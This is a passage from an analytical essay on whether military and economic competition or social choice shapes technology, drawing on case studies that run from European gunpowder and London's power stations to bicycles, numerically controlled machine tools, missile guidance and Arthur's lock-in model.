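If both rulers enter and each does the best he can given what the other does, they buy *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂) units between them, and ruler 1 expects to gain

*P* · (*c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂))² − *b*.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, entry costs 10, and both rulers pay 1 per unit. Each buys 25 units and expects to come out 15 ahead, so they fight. Now suppose ruler 2 pays 3 per unit, perhaps because his nobles resist taxes. He would expect only 6.25 from fighting, before paying the entry cost of 10, so he stays out. Ruler 1 takes the prize unopposed, and military spending falls from 50 to zero.

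Hoffman adds that rulers learn by fighting. Each unit of spending gives a chance of finding an improvement, and both sides copy the best one before the next war. Technology therefore advances fastest where rulers fight often and spend heavily, which requires a valuable prize, low entry costs and evenly matched opponents. Rulers must also use the technology in question in their wars and be able to copy each other fairly easily. Hoffman argues that only western Europe met all these conditions for gunpowder over several centuries. China's most dangerous enemies were often mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of limited use. Eighteenth-century India had frequent wars, but its rulers found it expensive to raise money. Japan's rulers competed intensely in war until one of them defeated the rest.

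Hoffman's evidence for the result is that European guns became cheaper relative to other goods and soldiers shot faster. He estimates that the firing rate per French infantryman grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1600 and 1750, which is very fast for a preindustrial economy. His explanation is harder to check, since nobody can observe the value a king placed on glory. Hoffman has to infer the prize and the costs from how often rulers fought and how much they taxed, but the frequency of war is part of what he wants to explain.

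The model still improves on the idea that competition alone drives technology. It allows for intense rivalry with little progress in guns, because the rivals may be unequal, poor or fighting mounted enemies. It also makes clear that the choices were made by kings, who gained the glory while taxpayers and conscripts bore most of the burden.

### Britain's small power stations

Dafoe's other main example comes from *Networks of Power* (1983), in which the historian Thomas Hughes compared the growth of electricity supply in several countries. Before the First World War, Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, which used 10 different frequencies. Berlin and Chicago had a few large stations. Engineers in all three cities had access to much the same equipment, and Hughes explained the difference largely by politics. British local authorities guarded their independence,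 and Parliament had protected them since the 1880s with laws that made it hard for one company to serve a wide area.

The war made this arrangement expensive. Munitions factories needed a great deal of power, coal was scarce, and the government pressed neighbouring utilities to connect their systems. (In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe put the change in the Second World War, but Hughes's story is about the First.)

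The later history is more complicated than Dafoe's summary suggests. An act of 1919 set up commissioners with little power to compel anyone. Parliament did not create the Central Electricity Board until 1926, eight years after the war, and the board had most of the national grid running by the mid-1930s. Supporters argued that expensive electricity handicapped British industry against American and German competitors, so rivalry was part of the debate. But the change required a parliamentary vote, and a decade or more passed between the pressure and the result. War and trade helped to override the British preference for local control in generation and transmission, where it cost the most, but not in distribution, where hundreds of local utilities went on selling electricity to their own customers until nationalisation in 1948.

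### Tests on thousands of years of data

Anyone can find a case to suit a theory, so a group led by Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, has tried to test theories of this kind on many societies at once. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) used a simulation of Africa and Eurasia. It divided the land into squares and recorded each square's habitat, its elevation and whether people farmed there in 1500 BCE (Smithsonian Magazine, *3000 Years of Human History Described in One Set of Mathematical Equations*). Farming squares began as small independent societies that attacked their neighbours, and the losers could adopt the winners' institutions. Large states needed institutions that help strangers cooperate, but these were a burden to maintain and tended to decay unless intense warfare favoured the societies that had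 them.

In the simulation, military technology, mainly that of mounted warfare, made war more intense. It began in squares next to the Eurasian steppe, where people first rode horses to war, and spread outward. The researchers compared where large states arose in the simulation with where they actually arose between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The model accounted for 65 percent of the variance in the historical data, but only 16 percent without the spread of military technology.

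That large difference doesn't show that competition selects technologies, because the researchers assumed that military technology would spread and tested whether its spread could help explain large states. Removing the technology also removed the only reason for anything in the model to begin near the steppe, so some of the lost 49 points may be due to geography rather than weapons. In *Math Explains History II*, Turchin called the paper "an unequivocal proof" that history can become a mathematical science, which is a strong claim to base on one good fit.

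Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, extended the model to include confederations of steppe nomads and ran alternative histories with particular mechanisms switched off or technologies changed. Such runs can show which parts of a model matter to its output. Because real history happened only once, they can't show whether those parts mattered as much in the past.

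A later study, *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to Dafoe's question by examining what predicts a society's military technology. The researchers used Seshat, a databank of coded historical and archaeological evidence, to study 373 societies that occupied 35 small regions around the world over almost 10,000 years. For each society they recorded the presence or absence of 46 items, such as particular metals, projectiles, kinds of armour, animals and fortifications, and combined them into one score. They then used conditions in one century to predict the score in the next.

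The strongest predictor of a region's military technology was its own level a century earlier. Other predictors were the spread of iron and cavalry, world population, closeness to the Silk Routes, and having a language related to that of other well-armed societies. Farm productivity had a smaller and less reliable effect. The full model accounted for 96 percent of the variation, but this overstates how much it explains, because weapons change slowly and a region's past level predicts its current one well. Without the terms for past levels and for influence from related societies, the model accounted for 72 percent.

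Neither the size of a society's population and territory nor the sophistication of its government made a consistent difference. Turchin and colleagues concluded that a society's weapons depended mainly on the network of contact and rivalry it belonged to. Their example is the Arabian Peninsula, which had no large states in the early first millennium but adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, as it was drawn into trade with Persia and Rome. They also found that regions came to share specific weapons over time. The first regions to have at least ten items in common with another region reached that level between 3000 and 2500 BCE, and more reached it in later centuries.

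This is roughly the pattern the selection account predicts, but other accounts predict it too. The study doesn't measure competition directly. Closeness to the Silk Routes puts a society within reach of traders and craftsmen as well as armies, so its effect could come from learning without any fear. World population rises through most of the period, but so does nearly every other possible cause. The data also don't separate invention from adoption, or adoption from conquest. A region looks the same in the data whether its people copied a neighbour's cavalry or were killed or subdued by it. The size of a kingdom doesn't measure what its people wanted, so the study can't show that preferences made no difference.

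In 2022 the Turchin group reversed the question and asked what makes societies larger and more complex. Their paper in *Science Advances* compared 17 possible causes, including the provision of public goods, class conflict and warfare, in more than 100,000 combinations. The best model combined agricultural productivity with military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. The group deserves credit for testing rival theories on the same data. With so many combinations, though, the best model may have come out ahead partly by chance, and it would be good to test it again on data the group hadn't used.

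Much of the quantitative research on social complexity relies on one database, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field, counts eight such studies, six of which use it. In 2019 a team including Peter Turchin used Seshat to argue in *Nature* that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the analysis had treated missing evidence as evidence of absence for about three-fifths of the observations on gods, and that the result depended on this choice. The original team retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a revised analysis that they said supported the same conclusion. Historians led by Edward Slingerland had also objected that research assistants without expert training did much of the coding, and that yes-or-no answers hid disagreements among specialists.

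The data on weapons are probably better than the data on gods because, unlike beliefs, spearheads survive in the ground. Turchin and colleagues also did not estimate missing scores for military technology, although they did estimate missing values of the predictors. But wood, leather and cloth rot, so societies that fought with equipment made from them may look less well equipped than they were.

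### Inventing the same thing twice

Heilbroner's argument from simultaneous invention doesn't depend on competition. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and asked in their title whether inventions are inevitable. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton, who had examined 264 such cases with Elinor Barber, argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He thought many discoveries appear to have had only one discoverer because the others gave up when they heard that somebody had got there first.

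The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that chance alone would produce many multiples. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. Several people will reach for some apples and no one for others. The number of people reaching for each apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the results are quite similar to Merton's count.

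| Hands on the same apple | Expected number of apples | Discoveries in Merton's count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not observable |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The bottom row contains too many discoveries for pure chance, so some ideas were easier to reach than others. The fit is otherwise close, so frequent multiples are compatible with more than a third of the available discoveries going unmade. But the unpicked apples remain on the tree, and if another 1,000 people reach for the original set in each generation, fewer than 1 in 100 apples will still be untouched after five generations. On this picture, nearly everything within reach is eventually discovered, and the timing depends on luck.

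Multiples also come mostly from people who read the same journals and had the same tools, so they tell us little about what an isolated civilisation would do. The one good comparison we have is between the Old World and the Americas, whose peoples had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years.

People in both the Americas and the Old World domesticated plants, built cities, dug irrigation canals, obeyed kings, kept calendars and fought organised wars. Mesoamericans invented writing, and Andean smiths worked gold, silver and copper. Neither side could have copied the other, so human needs and the properties of the physical world must narrow the possibilities a good deal. But there were also large differences. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans came. Inca officials governed millions of people and needed records as much as Roman officials did. They kept them on khipus,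 knotted cords that recorded numbers and perhaps more, where an Old World empire would have used a script.

The wheel is the best-known difference. Potters in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that roll on wheels and axles, so they knew the principle, but archaeologists have found no carts. The usual explanation, that Mesoamerica had no animals that could pull one, works well for wagons but not for wheelbarrows, which Chinese labourers pushed two thousand years ago. Steep terrain, a lack of metal tools for making sturdy axles, and cheap human porters may account for the rest. In the Old World, the historian Richard Bulliet showed that much of the Middle East gave up wheeled transport in late antiquity and the early Islamic centuries because camels carried goods more cheaply. Those societies had many neighbours and plenty of trade and war, but competition favoured the wheel only where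 it was economical.

Matthijs Maas, who works on the governance of AI, argues that people dismiss such cases too easily. In *No True Scotland*, written as criticalmaas, he criticises determinists who respond to every odd premodern technology by saying that the society in question wasn't a real technological civilisation. He finds fault with each criterion they might use. If we define a civilisation by its monuments, armies or roads, the claim that all civilisations converged on those things becomes circular. If we judge by what survives, we favour societies that built in stone. He mentions the wooden Kushan towers near modern Peshawar, which were hundreds of feet tall and repeatedly burned down after lightning strikes.

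Maas takes closeness to the Industrial Revolution more seriously than any other criterion. Heilbroner, returning to his subject many years after 1967, held that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent because no "economic force field" guided it. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what caused industrialisation. If coal was decisive, few earlier technologies mattered, but if printing or metalworking was, a different set did. He adds that slow-changing societies may even be better places to study an invention's effects, because the next invention doesn't arrive so soon to obscure them. He would therefore include premodern cases by default and argue about their weight afterwards.

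I don't see a good reply to him on admission, and a determinist who excludes every awkward case has stopped testing anything.

The selection account predicts unusual technologies in isolated societies, because these societies have no rivals to punish such choices. Khipus and cartless cities are therefore strong evidence against the idea that technology has only one possible path, but much weaker evidence against Dafoe's account. Stronger evidence against his account would be societies that did well despite keeping an inferior military technology for centuries beside hostile neighbours who had a better one.

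Contact between the hemispheres gives the selection account some support. The Aztec and Inca empires both fell within a few years of meeting Spanish soldiers with steel and horses, although smallpox and large numbers of local allies contributed greatly to the Spanish victories. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted the horse, became formidable cavalry and stayed largely independent until the 1880s. Maas notes that peoples without the technology of the great states sometimes defeated them, as the Sea Peoples may have done at the end of the Bronze Age, and that others prospered alongside empires for long periods. He accepts that competition can matter a great deal and leaves a full treatment of it for later work.

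### Which kinds of direction the evidence covers

Most of this evidence concerns the pace of technological change rather than its order. Japanese guns stopped improving when the wars stopped, French infantry fired faster as the wars went on, and the Turchin group's regressions measure how soon a region acquires weapons that others already have. Evidence from the Americas suggests that farming comes before cities and cities before empires, but also that an empire can exist without iron or the wheel, so the order is only partly fixed.

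The best evidence on how technology is used comes from the Japanese village that decided who could have a gun and what they could shoot. It favours deliberate choice, at least while a strong government kept the peace. There is little evidence on design, and Seshat records only whether a society had a type of weapon, not which of several workable versions it had. The khipu and the British power stations show that design can vary a great deal and that war or trade may later narrow it, but two examples are too few to show how common this is.

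## How social groups shape the design of a technology

Most of what scholars know about design comes from case studies, in which a sociologist or historian traces one kind of machine over a few decades and asks who wanted what from it. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, set out the method that many of these studies use. They took its central rule from the sociology of science, where David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. A sociologist who follows this rule can't explain physicists' belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays exist, and then explain their belief in N-rays, which a French physicist mistakenly reported in 1903, as wishful thinking.

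For machines, this rule means a historian can't explain a design's success by saying that it worked. People at the time disagreed about what "working" meant, and the historian has to explain how they came to agree. The rule protects well against hindsight, but it also makes it hard to conclude that one design was better than another, which is a problem when rivals are using the designs against each other.

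### The bicycle

In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals carried the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, about 3.2 metres for a 40-inch wheel and 4.8 metres for a 60-inch one. Fast riders therefore wanted the biggest wheel their legs could manage. They sat almost directly above its axle, and a stone in the road could pitch them head first over the handlebars.

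Researchers using Pinch and Bijker's method first identify the relevant social groups. According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a group is relevant if its members explicitly give the technology a meaning, so researchers look for people who talk about it in the same way. For the Ordinary bicycle, these groups included bicycle makers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who objected to cycling.

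The groups saw different problems in the same object, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretative flexibility. Young athletic men liked the Ordinary partly because it was dangerous and let them show off. Women had to ride it in long skirts, if they rode it at all, and older men worried about falling. Each complaint led to its own remedies, including tricycles, smaller front wheels and saddles set further back. The most successful was a chain driving the rear wheel, as on John Kemp Starley's Rover of 1885. If the chain turns a 30-inch wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, the rider goes as far as on a 60-inch wheel pedalled directly, and sits much closer to the ground.

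*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993) quotes Pinch and Bijker's description of this process as an alternation of "variation and selection". In their account, a design survives because the groups that matter accept it. Dafoe uses the same Darwinian vocabulary, but he means selection by war and trade.

The researcher then follows how the dispute ends, which Pinch and Bijker call closure. Sometimes people declare a problem solved, as when makers advertised a bicycle as safe and hoped riders would believe them. Sometimes a group accepts a design as the answer to a different problem from the one it was designed to solve. The standard example is the air tyre, summarised in *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes. John Boyd Dunlop, a Belfast vet who patented his tyre in 1888, thought it the best cure for vibration, which was worse on small wheels. Few people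 liked it at first, because it was ugly and difficult to engineer, and racing cyclists didn't care about vibration. When riders on air tyres began to win races, the racers adopted the tyre for its speed. After 1898 people took it for granted, along with the diamond-shaped frame, as a standard part of a bicycle.

A determinist can fairly reply that the air tyre prevailed because it was faster, since sceptics who raced on solid tyres lost, whatever they believed. But the races settled only which tyre was faster, and cyclists who wanted a comfortable ride had no obvious reason to let racers set the standard. The air tyre happened to suit both groups.

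People also choose the rules of a race, and those rules can affect which designs succeed. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the world record for distance cycled in an hour while lying back on a recumbent bicycle. The following year cycling's governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale, excluded recumbents from its races and records. Racing had helped to establish the air tyre, and it might have done the same for the recumbent without this exclusion.

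Finally, the researcher should relate the design to the wider society, for example to ideas about how respectable women should dress and travel. Pinch and Bijker developed this step least in 1984. Rosen tried to carry it out for the mountain bike, and he doubted that the original method deals adequately with conflicts between groups. The mountain bike is also a problem for the idea of closure, since its riders reopened a design that most people had considered finished for most of a century. Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, disputed the facts in Pinch and Bijker's account of the bicycle in *Technology and Culture* in 2002, and they defended their method in reply.

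### Machine tools and the US Air Force

Automatic machine tools are a better case than the bicycle for studying design under military pressure, because Cold War military spending funded them, while nobody's survival depended on the bicycle. A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal parts to shape. Until the 1940s, skilled machinists guided most of these tools by hand, eye and ear. Engineers wanted to automate them without losing their versatility, and the hard part was recording the instructions on tape.

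*Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) compares two ways of automating machine tools. General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed "record-playback" in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back produced copies. The alternative, numerical control, didn't need a machinist to make the first part. Instead, a programmer converted the blueprint into a mathematical description of the cutting tool's path, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold this idea to the US Air Force in 1949. He contracted most of the research out to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had a working numerically controlled milling machine three years later.

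Numerical control won, and small firms never saw record-playback. Noble rejects the explanation that numerical control was more precise, since both systems could work to a thousandth of an inch. He puts much more weight on money. The military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Up to 1953, despite a large campaign by MIT and the Air Force, only one machine-tool builder had invested its own funds in it. In 1955 its promoters persuaded the Air Force, which had ordered a stockpile of machine tools that traced a template, to order numerically controlled ones instead, although only one complete example existed. The Air Force then paid for more than 100 of these machines in its contractors' factories, including installation, maintenance and training. Research spending in the machine-tool industry rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

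The Air Force influenced the software in the same way. It wanted a programming language that could direct a cutter along up to five axes and that every contractor could share, so it backed an MIT language called APT. APT was powerful, but it needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Several aircraft plants already had simpler languages that worked, but managers made the plants switch to APT because the Air Force's contracts covered their costs plus a profit. Noble thinks the APT standard held back simpler languages for a decade. That hurt the smaller firms, which made up 83 percent of the metalworking industry in 1971 and had no such contracts.

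Noble's other explanation is that managers wanted control. Machinists often worked more slowly than they could, to protect their piece rates or stretch out the work, and managers could do little about it as long as the machinists held the skill. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in General Electric's history, and soon afterwards the company secretly began its automation project. One visitor to a demonstration of record-playback asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control put the process in management's hands, and asked "why shouldn't we have it?"

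These remarks are good evidence that some managers wanted control, but not that this decided the outcome. Noble himself lists more ordinary reasons. Record-playback couldn't cut the most complex aircraft parts, and it promised smaller savings on templates and on the fixtures that hold a part in place. He says he stresses control because other accounts leave it out. The British experience also suggests that money mattered more. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects in the mid-1950s to build automatic controllers for machine tools. The expected market never appeared, and the firms abandoned all four. British managers presumably wanted to control their machinists too, so the wish for control doesn't seem to have been enough to create a market.

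Rivalry with the Soviet Union determined part of this design. The Air Force wanted faster aircraft, which required a way to cut intricate parts for their wings and engines. But the rivalry did not require a shop making pump housings to use the same system as Lockheed. Market competition did not settle the choice between record-playback and numerical control either, because the two never had to compete for ordinary customers. The spread of numerical control therefore does not show that it was the fitter technology.

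Managers didn't get everything they had paid for, either. Castings were rough, tools wore down and programs contained errors, so the new machines still needed skilled people to watch them. Noble found shops where operators had set every machine to run at 70 or 80 percent of programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 percent. Others locked the controls, then found that the machines couldn't make good parts without the operators' corrections.

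Noble extended the argument in his book *Forces of Production* (1984). According to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*, the book had a polarised reception. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, wrote that large aerospace firms made up less than a tenth of the installed base and that numerical control was mainly a tool for small shops, where it raised skills. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, praised its history in his own letter but found its implication that automation almost inevitably deskills workers much less persuasive. Kuttner's point fits Noble's evidence, because cheap microprocessors had put programming within reach of small shops by 1984. This suggests that the Air Force's control over the design lasted for a generation at most.

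### Missile accuracy

*Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1993) argues that the steady improvement in the accuracy of nuclear missiles was neither natural nor unstoppable. The improvement looks like a pure product of rivalry because it happened over decades in which the United States and the Soviet Union aimed missiles at each other.

Whether accuracy is worth having depends on the target. Engineers measure it by the circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys its target whenever it lands within a distance *R*, its chance of success is roughly

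1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²).

The table assumes that *R* is 300 metres for a missile silo built to withstand a nuclear blast and 5 kilometres for a city.

| CEP | Chance of destroying the silo | Chance of hitting the city |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 1.5% | 98.7% |
| 400 m | 32% | nearly 100% |
| 220 m | 72% | nearly 100% |
| 100 m | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

The accuracy in the first row is enough for a government that only wants to threaten cities. Greater accuracy matters only to a government that wants to destroy the other side's missiles before launch, a strategy known as counterforce, but there it matters a great deal. Because *R* grows with the cube root of a bomb's explosive power, halving the CEP helps as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful.

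Course notes on *Inventing Accuracy* report that France and China did not pursue accuracy in the same way, because their doctrines and small forces made counterforce implausible. Rivalry with dangerous enemies led both countries to build nuclear missiles, but not to keep reducing the CEP.

Aircraft and missiles both use inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers track a vehicle's movements without any outside signal. Buyers of aircraft systems were mostly satisfied with an error that grew by about a mile for each hour of flight, so makers worked on cost, size and reliability instead of accuracy. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT and the Air Force's missile offices kept pursuing extreme accuracy, which led to the guidance unit of the MX missile. If gyroscopes naturally became more accurate as engineers learned more, aircraft systems should have improved in the same way.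 MacKenzie argues that laboratories and military offices organised themselves around the expectation of greater accuracy, and so made it come true.

Rivalry inside the Pentagon also helped shape missile design. The US Navy designed its first submarine missile, Polaris, to destroy cities in retaliation. That required much less accuracy, and it gave the Navy a mission distinct from the Air Force's. Some officers and engineers wanted to correct the guidance of later missiles by sighting on stars, but others resisted because the change threatened schedules, reliability and the Navy's idea of what its missiles were for. A first attempt on the Poseidon missile failed. The Navy later adopted star sightings on the first Trident missile for the sake of range and survivability, and the second Trident could threaten missile silos about as well as the MX. MacKenzie, quoted in Beauman (2020), compares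 nuclear politics to the politics of any office, which outsiders find "intricate, devious, and boring".

Soviet designers began with German V-2 technology, as the Americans partly did, but they preferred gas-bearing gyroscopes and had to work around weak onboard computers. A missile with a weak computer can "fly the wire", meaning that it keeps correcting its course back to a path calculated before launch, while one with a better computer can calculate a new path in flight. The evidence on Soviet guidance is thinner than on American guidance, since MacKenzie had to rely on what Western intelligence inferred from radar, satellite pictures and intercepted test signals.

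In the 1970s many in Washington feared a "window of vulnerability", in which a Soviet first strike could wipe out America's land-based missiles. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, uses Soviet records to show that the United States had considerably overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Soviet planners put the CEP of their improved missiles of that time at 350 to 400 metres, and the Soviet Union didn't deploy missiles with a CEP of about 220 metres until 1988. On the assumptions in the table, one warhead per silo would destroy a third of the silos at the earlier accuracy and nearly three-quarters at the later one. American planners were adapting in advance to a threat that arrived about ten years later than they expected, so this was vicarious selection based on a mistaken forecast.

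MacKenzie's evidence is partly consistent with technological determinism. Both superpowers, the only countries with enough warheads to make counterforce plausible, acquired missiles accurate enough to threaten silos. Their rivalry probably made that likely, but it didn't determine when it would happen, what kind of gyroscope and computer the missiles would use, or whether submarine-launched missiles would also be able to threaten silos. The timing mattered because a country that fears a first strike has a reason to launch early in a crisis.

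### Whether artefacts have politics

Langdon Winner was more interested in what a design does to people once it is built. His essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) makes two claims. The much weaker one is that a design can settle a dispute in a community, even if nobody planned it. For example, University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that suited large farms much better than small ones. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner thinks the researchers worked in a system that kept rewarding the same people, and he doesn't accuse them of plotting against small farmers.

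The stronger claim is that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power. Winner's example is the atom bomb, which is so dangerous that any state with one needs a strict chain of command to control it. If he is right, competition can shape politics indirectly, since a rival's bomb pushes a state to get its own, which then requires secrecy and hierarchy. This must be partly right, but it covers only the control of the weapon. Britain and the Soviet Union both had such a chain of command, but their political systems otherwise remained very different.

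Winner's best-known example of the modest claim is also his most disputed. Robert Moses built many of New York's parks and highways between the 1920s and the 1960s. Winner wrote that Moses made the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people away from places like Jones Beach. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), whose evidence for the motive came largely from one of Moses's associates.

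Bernward Joerges, a German sociologist, replied in 1999 that the authorities already banned buses from the parkways, that low bridges were common on such roads and that people could reach the beach by other routes. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper produced a bus timetable for Jones Beach the same year. In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges and found that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway averaged about nine feet of clearance, compared with about ten on two similar parkways north of the city. These measurements make Caro's story somewhat more believable. But a twelve-foot bus wouldn't have fitted under either set of bridges, so the one-foot difference can't have kept anybody off the beach.

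The bridges therefore support Winner's argument less well than the tomato harvester does, since a traffic rule already excluded buses. They still illustrate why he cared about objects. A state can repeal a traffic rule quickly, but buses still couldn't use the road until it rebuilt the bridges.

### Groups with no voice

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), Winner complained that constructivists study how a technology comes about but lose interest in its effects on people's lives. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant, and what happens to groups that powerful people have kept out of the discussion. In *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), Klein and Kleinman argued that Pinch and Bijker's picture of groups negotiating until all are satisfied assumes the groups are roughly equal, when some have far more money, expertise or legal authority.

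In the case of machine tools, researchers who find the relevant groups by looking for people who talk about a machine will miss the owners of small machine shops. These owners never saw record-playback and so had nothing to say about it, but they probably had more to gain from it than anybody else. Noble noticed them because he began by asking who had power over the design.

Constructivists have partly answered the criticism. The list of groups around the Ordinary includes women, few of whom rode it, so the method can cover people whom a design excludes if somebody recorded their views. In his later work, Bijker gives more attention to power and to the shared assumptions that limit what a group can imagine. A structure such as the Air Force's budget acts through people who can be named, so a careful case study can include it. These replies show that a good researcher can avoid the problem,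 but the method includes no check that would alert a careless researcher to it.

Defenders of the selection account have a different complaint, that constructivist studies usually cover a few decades and losing a competition often takes longer. This is one reason Misa found that authors' conclusions varied with the scale of their work. Noble's essay was published in 1979, just before Japanese firms took much of the American machine-tool industry's market during the 1980s with cheaper, more standardised numerically controlled machines. The essay already contained a sign of this, since Noble mentions that the computer-controlled machines at General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, tended to be Japanese.

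Noble wrote that American builders, with the Air Force as their customer, had no incentive to make less expensive machines. This eventually hurt them in market competition. But competition didn't bring back record-playback or determine who should write the programs. The long-term outcome therefore supports Dafoe on cost but mostly doesn't affect Noble's argument about control.

### Choices by a public

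In most of these cases only a few people shaped the technology, often deliberately, and the public did not choose collectively. Makers, racers and buyers settled the bicycle's design, and a sports federation later defended it. Air Force officers, MIT engineers and corporate managers chose numerical control. They spent public money, but voters never considered whether machinists should program their own machines.

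A case study can show that a technology could have been different, but it doesn't give anyone the power to change it. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, thinks constructivists misdirected their efforts. They spent decades refuting a strict determinism that few scholars held, while technology in the United States became hardly any more democratic. He gives the example of the word "agribusiness", which made the industrial, centralised farm sound like the next stage of history and helped to justify government support for it.

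The use of computer-controlled machines at a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, comes closer to a public choice. Noble compared the factory with the plant in Lynn, which was about the same size, made similar products and used the same types of machine. Managers at Lynn did not let operators edit the programs and often locked the controls, while operators at Kongsberg did all the editing. A programmer at Kongsberg told Noble that the operator knew best.

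Norwegian law had given unions a right to information about new technology. In 1971 the Iron and Metalworkers' Union hired the government-run Norwegian Computing Center to study computer systems. The union then negotiated formal agreements that gave it a say in decisions about technology, and its Kongsberg branch appointed a "data shop steward" to examine every new system. The branch also appointed a second man to make sure the steward didn't start to think like a manager. Noble says the arrangement was unusual even for Norway and depended on a very strong local union.

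Kongsberg made weapons for a NATO country on the Soviet border, so military rivalry didn't rule out this way of using the machines. Noble gives no cost figures for the two plants, but he reports that Lynn's restrictions lowered quality and left more machines idle.

The U.S. Senate also made a deliberate choice about missile accuracy, but later reversed it. In 1971 it rejected a proposal by Senator James Buckley to fund missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, partly because opponents feared the Soviet Union would see them as preparation for a first strike. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked for more accurate missiles so that a president could order a limited nuclear attack, and the Senate approved the money.

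## How early choices persist and how policy redirects invention

The US Air Force paid for numerical control for about ten years, but factories went on using it for decades. The effects of an early push can last this long when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The economist Brian Arthur modeled this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his simple model, two societies with the same tastes and engineering can end up with different machines.

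### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and keep what they choose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose in random order. Each person also benefits when more people have already adopted the same technology, for example because its makers have had more practice.

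Suppose someone prefers B by a margin *d* and gains *r* from each earlier adopter. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* have adopted B, this person chooses A when

*r* · *a* > *d* + *r* · *b*, or *a* − *b* > *d*/*r*.

With *d* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, new arrivals who prefer B choose A once A leads by more than 20 users. Those who prefer A also choose it, so B never gets another user. Economists call this lock-in. If people who prefer A feel equally strongly, B locks in once it leads by more than 20.

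Until then, each new user is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. Both technologies start with an even chance of winning, and the contest lasts for 441 users on average. If A gains a lead of 10 by chance, its probability of winning rises to about 74 percent. Somebody who knew everyone's tastes and both technologies' costs could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

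The result depends on *r* being positive. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as companies run out of good dam sites, so a large lead for it drives new users away. Arthur shows that in such cases the market settles near an even split and the effects of early accidents average out.

Lock-in also makes it harder for a government to change course. The table uses the same numbers to show how large a subsidy each new user of B would need after A has pulled ahead.

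| A's lead | To win over people who prefer B | To win over everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | more than 0.5 | more than 20.5 |
| 100 | more than 40 | more than 60 |
| 500 | more than 240 | more than 260 |

A subsidy for B that wins over only the people who prefer B stops A's lead from growing but doesn't close it. A subsidy that wins over everybody eventually drives A out. Arthur therefore thinks governments will struggle to keep two such technologies in balance. He also thinks a government with a clear favourite should help it at the start, though he admits it may be hard to know then which technology deserves the help.

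The model simplifies by assuming that users can't wait to see which technology is winning and that nobody owns the technologies or cuts prices to get ahead. Allowing for foresight may not reduce lock-in, since Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about other people's choices can make it worse. Weaker benefits from adoption delay lock-in. Halving *r* roughly doubles the lead a technology needs and quadruples the average wait. When *Competing Technologies* (2010) halved the benefit in a simulation, neither technology had locked in among 10,000 adopters in many of the runs. Both technologies can also survive if the benefits of experience run out.

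Arthur suggests that petrol cars beat steam cars because one or two petrol designs were temporarily better between 1896 and 1898, and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol cars and built them in quantity. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one, with fuel costs no higher and perhaps lower. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that path dependence is probably overstated, because some technologies were much more viable and would have won even after heavy early investment in a rival. The disagreement is hard to settle because steam cars never had the decades of development that petrol cars did.

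### The keyboard

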